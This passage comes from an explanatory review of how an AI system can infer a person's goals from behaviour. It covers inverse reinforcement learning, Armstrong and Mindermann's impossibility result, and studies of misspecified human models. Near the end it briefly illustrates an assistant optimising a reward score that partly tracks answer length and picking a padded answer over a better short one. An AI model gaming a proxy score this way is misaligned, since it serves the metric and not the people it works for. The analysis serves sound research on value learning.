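Here λ is the share of answers that come from people without a view, which a designer could estimate by repeating some questions. If λ is 0.3 and these people pick either option equally often, no single answer can shift the odds between two goals by more than a factor of 5.7, however high β is, whereas the standard formula sets no such limit.

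None of these additions determines which goal the assistant should serve. A good model of how goals change would predict both that heroin makes people want heroin and that strawberries can become a favourite food. A designer could forbid any plan whose benefit depends on changing what the person wants. This would stop the assistant from giving people heroin, but also from suggesting that they try strawberries again.

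## Why behaviour alone cannot settle which likelihood is right

In every method so far, a designer has supplied at least an outline of how people choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's learner could work out that Alice was probably naive and Beth sophisticated only because the researchers had already described both kinds of planner. Without such descriptions, a learner would have to infer the planner and the reward together, and even a large record of behaviour cannot settle which planner is right.

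The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against this hope in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He describes the easiest version of the problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any series of observations, including how the person would answer any question. The learner has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

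The difficulty arises when an assistant is supposed to do better than the person. Suppose a traveller always reaches the airport four hours before a flight. An assistant that predicts this perfectly can order the taxi for the usual time, but choosing a better time requires knowing whether the traveller overestimates the queues or enjoys a long lunch at the airport. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but here even perfect predictions only let the assistant imitate the traveller. Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair" because it determines which parts of their behaviour an assistant should keep. Christiano expects such a model to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

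Narrow tasks are an exception. People drive from one place to another fairly rationally, so a simple error model is good enough. Christiano doubts that such a model will work for designing a city or running a company.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in mathematical form. They treat the planner, biases included, as a function p that takes in a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π completely and only has to find the planner and reward function behind it. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood is

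P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p)

Here R is the goal g, π is the human input u, and the sum runs over all planners. A planner turns each reward function into exactly one policy, so P(π|R, p) is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of a reward function is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn it into the observed behaviour, which is undefined without a prior over planners.

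The smallest example is a person who picks cake over salad. The table shows what three planners would do with two possible rewards.

| Planner | Person likes cake | Person hates cake |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, who takes the better option | Cake | Salad |
| Minimiser, who takes the worse option | Salad | Cake |
| Indifferent chooser, who takes cake whatever it is worth | Cake | Cake |

Suppose the designer gives these planners prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The choice of cake then has a likelihood of 0.98 if the person likes cake and 0.10 if the person hates it. Starting from even odds, the learner becomes 91 percent confident that the person likes cake. If the three planners are equally probable, both likelihoods are two thirds and the learner stays at 50 percent. If the designer instead swaps the original probabilities of the maximiser and the minimiser, the learner's confidence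 falls to 9 percent. Observing more lunches doesn't help, because every combination that fits the first choice also predicts cake on every later day.

The general theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

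An assistant in this position can't protect itself by being cautious. Suppose one dish is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and the assistant serves cake with probability q. Its expected loss is 2(1 − q) if the person likes cake and 2q if the person hates it. The safest choice is q = 0.5, which loses 1 in either case, half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to all environments:

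max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In this formula π is the assistant's policy, and Reg(π, R) is its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for R. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including many that no person has, so we can't infer from it how badly a real assistant would do.

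### When more environments help

Reward functions can be ambiguous even when the planner is known. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Under the Boltzmann model, this reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a reward function of this kind exists for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, but it may not be the person's own.

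Suppose someone turns left at a junction nine times in ten because there is a bakery on the street to the left. The logarithmic rule gives turning left a reward of −0.1 and turning right a reward of −2.3, as if the person cared about the turn itself. If the bakery moves to the street on the right, this reward function wrongly predicts that the person will keep turning left.

Watching the person after the move would expose the mistake. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for agents of the kind they study, observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant. But the result holds only if the planner is known. Someone who hates the bakery and always does what they like least would also follow it to its new address, so watching them after the move does not rule out the reversed explanation.

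### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Most people would dismiss the minimiser as far-fetched. Scientists generally favour the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor, and a learner could do the same by giving simpler planner–reward pairs a higher prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, at least three strange explanations are very simple:

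- The planner always returns the person's actual policy, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

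An assistant that maximised the first of these reward functions would have no reason to do anything in particular. One that maximised the second would copy the person, mistakes included, and one that maximised the third would avoid doing anything the person would do.

None of the three strange pairs can be much longer to describe than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Given that simplest pair, a short instruction applies its planner to its reward function, which produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three strange pairs.

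The reversed reward is just as easy to construct. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the true pair is (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour, and describing it takes only two more minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

A small difference in length can still matter, because under a prior that halves a pair's probability with every extra bit, a pair ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. But which pair is longer depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is to find the smallest number, the minimiser would be the shorter planner. One could even invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases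 by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the steps described above are short. How short they have to be is a matter of intuition, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

In another informal part of the theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the strange ones, which would make a simplicity prior misleading. They give three arguments. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each product, and it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing a counterargument, so labelling the mistakes requires information that is not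 in the behaviour. Third, philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for separating mistakes from preferences.

These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but the strange pairs are complicated too, because each contains a full description of the person's behaviour. The shortest program for that behaviour might work by applying the person's real planner to their real rewards. The true pair would then be the simplest, and the three strange ones would be slightly longer. Physics is a partial parallel, because looking for simple laws has worked well there even though the laws of nature are complicated and could be replaced with a list of everything that ever happens. However, physicists can test a law by setting up new conditions, whereas (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same result in every experiment. So even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the reversed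 reward remains.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that similar results hold if the measure includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three strange pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other strange pairs to replace them.

### What people assume about one another

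People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and in both cases Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell which explanation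 was true by checking whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to assume that its variables meant what their names suggested, and a human brain has no named variables.

Both of Alice's possible planners are rational, so the ambiguity comes from her beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity in general by examining which actions remain possible when an observer is uncertain about an agent's model of the world.

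A task with a known goal can remove some of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game. By fixing the reward and restricting what the players might believe, the researchers could infer how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. In the cake example, if a guest asks for salad and the person brings it, assuming that the person wants to please the guest rules out the minimiser. To apply this result to the person's own lunch, we also have to assume that people plan for themselves the same way they plan for guests.

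Stated goals help in a similar way. If someone eats the cake and then says "I wish I'd had the salad", a learner that trusts such remarks will count the cake as a mistake. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it, and the same record would equally fit a person who always says the opposite of what they think. The learner has to assume that people usually know what they want and usually tell the truth about it. These assumptions are much easier to accept than a complete theory of human error, though Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers show that sincere people can be wrong about their choices.

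Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's argument to RLHF and IRL, whose data record what people chose, not what they should have chosen. It also rejects the reply that designers could assume an ethical framework and estimate its details from data, because assuming that human values form a utility function is itself a value judgement. That is true, but some value judgements are more doubtful than others. Few people would dispute that tennis players want to win, but many would object to a designer deciding which of their pleasures were mistakes.

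### Trying to learn the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a learner could get with a few such assumptions. Their planner was a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each move. All their methods assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed reward, so they tried two additional assumptions:

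- **Some goals are known.** The learner first sees tasks in which it knows what the person wants, and trains the planner on these. It then holds the planner fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in other tasks.
- **People plan fairly well.** The learner has no tasks with known goals. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

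The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Six kinds chose without noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. The overconfident and underconfident people misjudged how likely their moves were to go as intended. The other six kinds used the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. The researchers then calculated how much true reward an assistant would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred rewards. The table gives averages over all twelve.

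| How the learner obtained its planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann planning | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. A learner that fitted the planner and rewards together, without starting from optimal planning, recovered almost nothing of value. It scored 2.6 percent for each of the twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on their behaviour, as with the indifferent chooser. Yet after the researchers moved the walls, it predicted the optimal person's moves 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from optimal planning. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore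 have selected the one that inferred rewards less well.

With a suitable assumption, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann planning. But the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 86 to 89 percent for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also did better than both learned planners for all five biased people whose choices had no noise, although it wrongly treated them as nearly optimal. It did very badly when choices were noisy. For a person who was optimal except for choosing by the Boltzmann rule, it obtained 9 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 91 percent for the learned planners.

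Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in what is known about human biases. Better networks could reduce the imprecision, but the learner would still need some assumption to start from. It would also need a lot of data. Each method used 8,000 demonstrations, all from simulated people whose planners stayed the same from task to task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

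### Choosing among fewer planners

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, but behaviour can reveal much more if the designer considers only a few. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that two mental systems, one of them deliberate, jointly produce each choice. Given this model, choices from sets of two and three options are enough to identify the person's deliberate preferences and predict choices from larger sets. The option a person chooses most often is not always the one they rank highest. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) similarly gives conditions under which choice data reveal what share of a population belongs to each of several assumed types. These guarantees no longer apply if the real population contains a type missing from the list.

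Behaviour can fail to distinguish even two candidate likelihoods. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees what a person chooses but not how the choices turn out. Suppose a café's coffee is good half the time and its tea 80 percent of the time, but one customer notices only half of the good cups and takes the rest for bad ones. To this customer, coffee seems good 25 percent of the time and tea 40 percent. An unbiased customer at a worse café, where those are the real figures, would order exactly the same way if both began with the same beliefs and learned by the same rule. No record of orders can therefore show whether a customer needs a better café or already has one and misjudges it. In simulations, statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices per person were right half the time, no better than chance.

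Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer who can intervene may be able to detect confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. In their model, people with this bias explain away bad results more readily the surer they are that an option is good, so they keep choosing it when an unbiased person would soon give it up. In a simulation with a strong bias, 16 failures in a row were enough to classify about 95 percent of people correctly, assuming both types were equally common.

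The researchers say that so many failures would be far too disruptive, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test also can't detect the customer who misses half the good cups, because a bad cup seems bad to both customers. It works only if the person is either unbiased or biased in the assumed way, but someone who keeps ordering bad coffee might just like talking to the barista. It is an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

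Another approach replaces the detailed model of the planner with a limit on how much reward the person loses through mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function under which each person falls short of the best possible reward by no more than an assumed amount. Suppose the rewards of cake and salad add up to 1, and someone picks cake 70 percent of the time. If the designer assumes that this person loses at most 0.07 on average, cake must be worth between 0.45 and 0.62. If cake were worth less, the person would lose too much by choosing it so often, and if it were worth more, they would lose too much by sometimes choosing salad. If the limit is 0.7 instead, cake could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

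Each additional person observed can narrow the range further. The researchers prove that observing a varied enough group can leave only reward functions that lead to the best behaviour, even if nobody in the group came close to behaving that way. They also construct cases in which a Boltzmann model stays wrong by a fixed amount while their method comes arbitrarily close to the right answer. These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. If a designer sets a limit too low, the method can discard the true reward function, and observing more people will not restore it.

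## How far an error in the likelihood spreads and how to check for it

In practice, a wrong likelihood has much the same result as a limit that is set too low, even though a Bayesian learner never discards a goal outright. As inputs accumulate, nearly all the probability moves to one goal, and if the likelihood is wrong, that goal may be the wrong one.

### Why more data does not correct a wrong likelihood

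Each input multiplies the odds between two goals by a likelihood ratio, so the logarithms of these ratios add up. After n independent inputs, the log-odds of goal g₁ over goal g₂ have changed on average by

n × [D(P*, P(·|g₂)) − D(P*, P(·|g₁))]

P* stands for how the person really produces inputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a model predicts:

D(P*, P) = Σ P*(u) log [P*(u) / P(u)]

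The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the real probabilities and the model's is zero if they match and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

If the likelihood is correct, the true goal has a divergence of zero, and no other goal can have a lower one. When the likelihood is wrong, the true goal has a positive divergence and another goal may have a smaller one. The posterior then settles on the goal whose predictions are closest to the data. In the earlier choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, a learner that assumes patience gains about 2.5 nats of evidence for the wrong goal each time an impatient person who values the larger reward chooses. After ten choices, the learner is nearly certain of the wrong goal, at odds of more than ten billion to one.

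*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that a wrong likelihood also makes the learner's uncertainty estimates unreliable. If a person gives every answer four times out of habit and the learner counts the repetitions as independent, its 95 percent intervals will be half as wide as they should be and will contain the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w below one:

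P(g|u) ∝ P(u|g)^w P(g)

Setting w = ¼ gives intervals of the right width for the person who says everything four times. For the impatient person, it only delays the error, since the learner assigns the same probability to the wrong goal after forty choices as it otherwise would after ten.

Jewson also reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with a measure of fit that limits the influence of outliers, such as a single careless click. When the model is wrong, these methods converge to a different answer than the standard posterior does, but that answer is not guaranteed to be the true goal.

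### Where the errors come from

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans list three things an IRL system can get wrong about a person: the actions available to them, the information they have, and their long-term plans.

Mistakes about actions include the choice-set errors described earlier, but they can also arise at an earlier step, when software classifies behavior as actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. A learner that treats the blow as a choice will draw conclusions about his values. Whether those conclusions are justified depends on what went on in his mind, which the video doesn't show.

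A learner can be misled just as badly when it lacks information about the person. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, they may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong bottle, or want one of its side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal. If someone keeps resetting a password because they forget it, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

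Long-term plans cause trouble because most records are short. Internet companies have brief records of very many people, but records that cover one person's whole life for months are uncommon. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with opinion polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points, such polls can't show whether two percent of voters switched to her, or six percent switched to her and four percent away. Even a long record of one person can be systematically incomplete. A student's browsing history shows months of reading course notes, but probably not the exam or the internship that followed, so a learner could easily conclude that the student likes reading course notes.

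They also calculated what a learner would infer about someone who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. One learner assumed that people plan optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that the person didn't care about the paper. When the person wrote it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second learner observed the same behavior but allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never became confident that the person didn't care. Acting on the first learner's estimate on day six would have been a mistake.

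### When a small error has a small effect

No designer will have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct likelihood leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that in the worst case it may not, but that under further assumptions it does. They study learners that return the single best-fitting reward function instead of a posterior.

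The pessimistic result is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any record of actions, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward function is far from the one the learner infers. The squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means that low numbers are better, and a θ near 1 means that high numbers are better. The person's true θ is near 0, and they follow the assumed model, except that they are a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1 than the model predicts. If the learner observes only one pick, and it is 1, it infers a θ near 1.

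But if the interval covers a trillionth of the range, the person would pick a number inside it less than once in a thousand tries. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the person's bias on exactly the actions in the record, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

The optimistic result is a bound on the average squared error:

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̂ is the inferred parameter and θ the true one. D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions given the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere by at least c.

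With plenty of data, a wrong reward function can fit better than the true one by at most D, because D is the true one's total misfit. The downward bend makes the fit worse by at least (c/2) times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameter. The true parameter is therefore at most √(2D/c) from the best-fitting one.

This is less reassuring when c is small. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 decides between an option worth θ and one worth nothing, where θ is between 0 and 5. At θ = 5, the chooser almost always takes the first option, so the curve is nearly flat and c is only 0.0066. Even a divergence of 0.01 nats, which few designers could hope to improve on, would then allow an error of about 1.7 in θ.

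The assumption can also fail completely. It requires, roughly, that an action never becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as the reward parameter rises. Hong and colleagues found a simple grid that violates this, where going up from the centre square is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also work out what the bound implies for particular biases. For a person whose discount factor is γ* and a model that assumes γ̃,

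D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a real one of 0.8, the right-hand side is 8 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 40 nats. This is no help at all. In such a task the assumed model can't give any action a probability below about e⁻²¹, so D could never exceed 21 nats however the person behaved. The formula shows that the error disappears as the two discount factors come together, but not that it is small at realistic values.

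### What the experiments found

The simulations gave more encouraging results than the formula. Simulated people moved through small grids, avoiding lava and choosing between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this chance, and others were short-sighted. The researchers increased each bias step by step while the learner kept assuming noisy rationality. The error in the inferred reward grew as the person diverged from the learner's model, but less than proportionally.

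The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the player's steering. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and another had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the pooled play and treated this network as the true human policy. The learner's model was a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation network. As the researchers gradually increased the network's share, the error in the inferred position shrank, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

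This is useful evidence that real human mistakes don't behave like the adversarial example. But the test favoured the optimistic view. The learner had only one number to infer, and every step moved the model straight towards the policy that had generated the data. A designer who replaces one theory of human error with a better one may instead correct some of the model's errors and introduce others.

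### Which errors are harmless

Another approach is to work out exactly which errors in a given model are tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function under which its assumed model would produce the person's behaviour. They define two standards for a good enough answer. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

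They apply these standards to the three most common models. One of them, maximum causal entropy, resembles the Boltzmann model but assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann | The person may follow any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | Only a wrong β |
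| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The default likelihood does fairly well in the middle row. Suppose someone picks their favourite of three snacks 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, however much they like them. This isn't Boltzmann choice, but a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 still correctly identifies the favourite, placing it 2.1 points above the other two. However, it wrongly rates those two equally, so it can't determine which to bring if the favourite has sold out.

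The condition in that row also separates noise from bias. The daily smoker who wishes to quit and the traveller who never thinks of the bicycle both choose a worse option most often, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

A wrong β is harmless for Skalse and Abate's learner because it has unlimited data and can rescale its rewards to compensate. The earlier warnings about setting β too high still apply to a learner that has only ten observed choices and a fixed list of goals. Even with unlimited data, the scale matters if an assistant has to compare the person's rewards with something else, such as the inconvenience of being interrupted with a question.

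### Why a wrong discount factor is not harmless

Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly any sensible model fails both standards if it assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition model (the probabilities that actions lead to particular states). They expected that a slight error would at least produce a similar reward function, but left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed.

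Different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. Suppose someone can walk from home to work directly or by way of a café, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 90 points to their reward for the step from home to the café, and subtracting 100 from their reward for the step from the café to work, wouldn't change their behaviour. At home, the later loss counts for 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, so it cancels the gain. At the café, they can only go on to work, so the loss doesn't affect any choice. We therefore can't tell from any record of their walks which of the two reward functions they have.

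An assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.89 would value the two changes at 90 and 89 points, a difference of 1 point in favour of the café. If the changes were worth 9,000 and 10,000 points before discounting, the difference would be 100 points, enough to outweigh almost anything else the person cares about. Large enough changes can reverse the assistant's decision, however close the two discount factors are.

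A wrong transition model causes the same kind of problem. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right might be equally likely to end up straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the average rewards for stepping in the other directions match too, the person behaves identically under both functions. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalizes it.

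Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 they are essentially unrelated. If the discount factor or the transition model is even slightly wrong, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

They prove a similar result for small differences in behaviour. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who likes cake 0.01 points more than salad picks cake 50.25 percent of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 percent of the time. A tiny error in the model could therefore reverse the inferred preference. This matters little if the person is almost indifferent, because the wrong dish leaves them only 0.01 points worse off. It matters more if they care a great deal but choose very unreliably, and we can't tell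 the two cases apart from choices alone.

### How the pessimistic and optimistic results fit together

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They also object to squared distance as a measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations in their paper.

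The theorems don't conflict, because Hong and colleagues' bound applies where the person's behaviour responds to every change in the reward function, while the impossibility results depend on changes that don't affect behaviour. In the café example, adding 90 points and subtracting 100 doesn't change the probability of any action. The log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The learners in the grid and Lunar Lander experiments each had to infer only one number, which leaves little room for changes that don't affect behaviour.

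Skalse and Abate's results also concern the worst case, in which a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people have reward functions in which thousands of points cancel almost exactly. If the designer can exclude such functions, a guarantee is more likely to be possible. The 2023 paper gives an extreme example, in which only one step in the task carries any reward. The best policy is then the same for every discount factor, so assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm.

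In practice, how far an error in the likelihood spreads probably depends on how much freedom the reward function has. If the reward function has only a few weights on well-chosen features, a modest error in the likelihood is likely to cause a modest error in the reward. If it is a neural network that can assign any number to any step, the data leave many aspects of it undetermined. However, restricting the reward function to a few features may rule out the true one.

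Observing people in more than one environment can also help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task, such as the friction of an object that a robot has to move. The learner calculates the curvature of the log-likelihood in each direction and picks conditions that will be informative where its reward estimate is least certain. The resulting reward functions transferred as well as those from other methods, with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations. The method assumes that the expert plans by the rule in the model. If the expert doesn't, for instance because β is wrong, the method's guarantee still holds, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of that rule.

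### Checking a likelihood before relying on it

No test of behaviour can prove that a likelihood is right, because a model in which the person minimises the negated reward predicts the same behaviour. A designer can still catch many ordinary mistakes with five checks.

One check is to simulate inputs from the fitted model and compare them with real ones, preferably on a feature that the fitting ignored. Suppose someone chooses sweet snacks for ten days and savoury ones for the next ten. A Boltzmann model with equal rewards for the two matches the overall count. But its simulated records switch between sweet and savoury nine or ten times on average, and only about one in 26,000 has at most one switch. The real record has one, so the person's goal has probably changed, or something else has made the choices depend on one another. For a language model that role-plays users, the designer could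 compare the length and directness of simulated and real requests.

This check misses errors in the likelihood when a wrong goal still predicts the choices closely. The impatient person who values the larger reward takes the small one 91 percent of the time, and a model that assumes the person is patient and has the wrong goal predicts 88 percent. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 440 choices, long after the learner had become certain.

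The usual safeguard against overfitting is to test the model on inputs held out from fitting. Holding out whole people or whole situations is best, because a model can predict one person's habits in a familiar setting without capturing the reasons for them. A likelihood that does worse than simple guessing on new situations is clearly wrong.

Accurate predictions are only limited evidence that a model has identified a person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that says the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Suppose it gives the person's actual behavior a probability of 0.99 on each boring day and 0.01 on the final day, for a total log loss of 5.6. A model with the right goal but a slightly inaccurate account of how the person plans might give every day 0.94, for a total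 of 6.2. Lower log loss is better, so this measure favors the model with the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, here the one for day 100, but the designer has to know which predictions those are.

A reward function can also predict well until an assistant starts to optimize it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a score that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature is length, and each has half the weight. If longer answers in the training data also happen to be better, the score will look accurate, even on held-out data from the same source. An assistant might have to choose between a short answer that 90 percent of readers would accept and a padded one that 70 percent would. If length is 0 for the short answer and 1 for the padded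 one, their scores are 0.45 and 0.85, so the assistant picks the padded answer.

In a sensitivity analysis, the designer should vary the assumptions about β, the choice set and the type of bias, and compare the assistant's decisions instead of its probabilities. Jewson notes that comparing posteriors is difficult when models have different parameters, but the assistant chooses from the same lunches under every model, so its decisions can be compared. In the earlier lunch example, a sandwich is worth 1 under either goal, while soup is worth 2 under goal A and 0 under goal B. Suppose the prior for A is now 55 percent and the person has just taken a sandwich.

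| Assumption | Probability of goal A | Expected reward of soup | What the assistant orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup was available, β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.91 | Sandwich |
| Soup was available, β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.68 | Sandwich |
| Soup was available, β = 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Sandwich |
| Soup had sold out, any β | 0.55 | 1.10 | Soup |

A designer who varied only β would conclude that the decision was safe. Varying the choice set shows that the decision depends on whether there was any soup, which is easy to find out. But the analysis covers only the alternatives someone thought of. If nobody considers that the shopper may have overlooked the cheaper peanuts, every version of the model will lead to the same wrong pack.

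The designer can also add a "none of these" hypothesis to the list of goals, as GOOD does with "Unspecified". This hypothesis needs its own broad likelihood. Suppose there are ten snacks and "none of these" gives each a probability of 10 percent. Its prior is 5 percent, and the rest is split equally between "sweet" and "savoury". The person keeps choosing a snack that has a probability of 2 percent under "sweet" and 1 percent under "savoury". The probability of "none of these" rises to 26 percent after one choice, 68 percent after two and 92 percent after three. Without this hypothesis, the probability of "sweet" would be 89 percent after three choices.

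The "none of these" hypothesis wins only if every listed goal fits badly. The traveller who never thinks of the bicycle takes the taxi every time, which a preference for taxis explains very well, so "none of these" would lose. The result also depends on how many options share the hypothesis's probability. With a thousand snacks instead of ten, each would get 0.1 percent, and "none of these" would lose to "sweet" in the snack example too.

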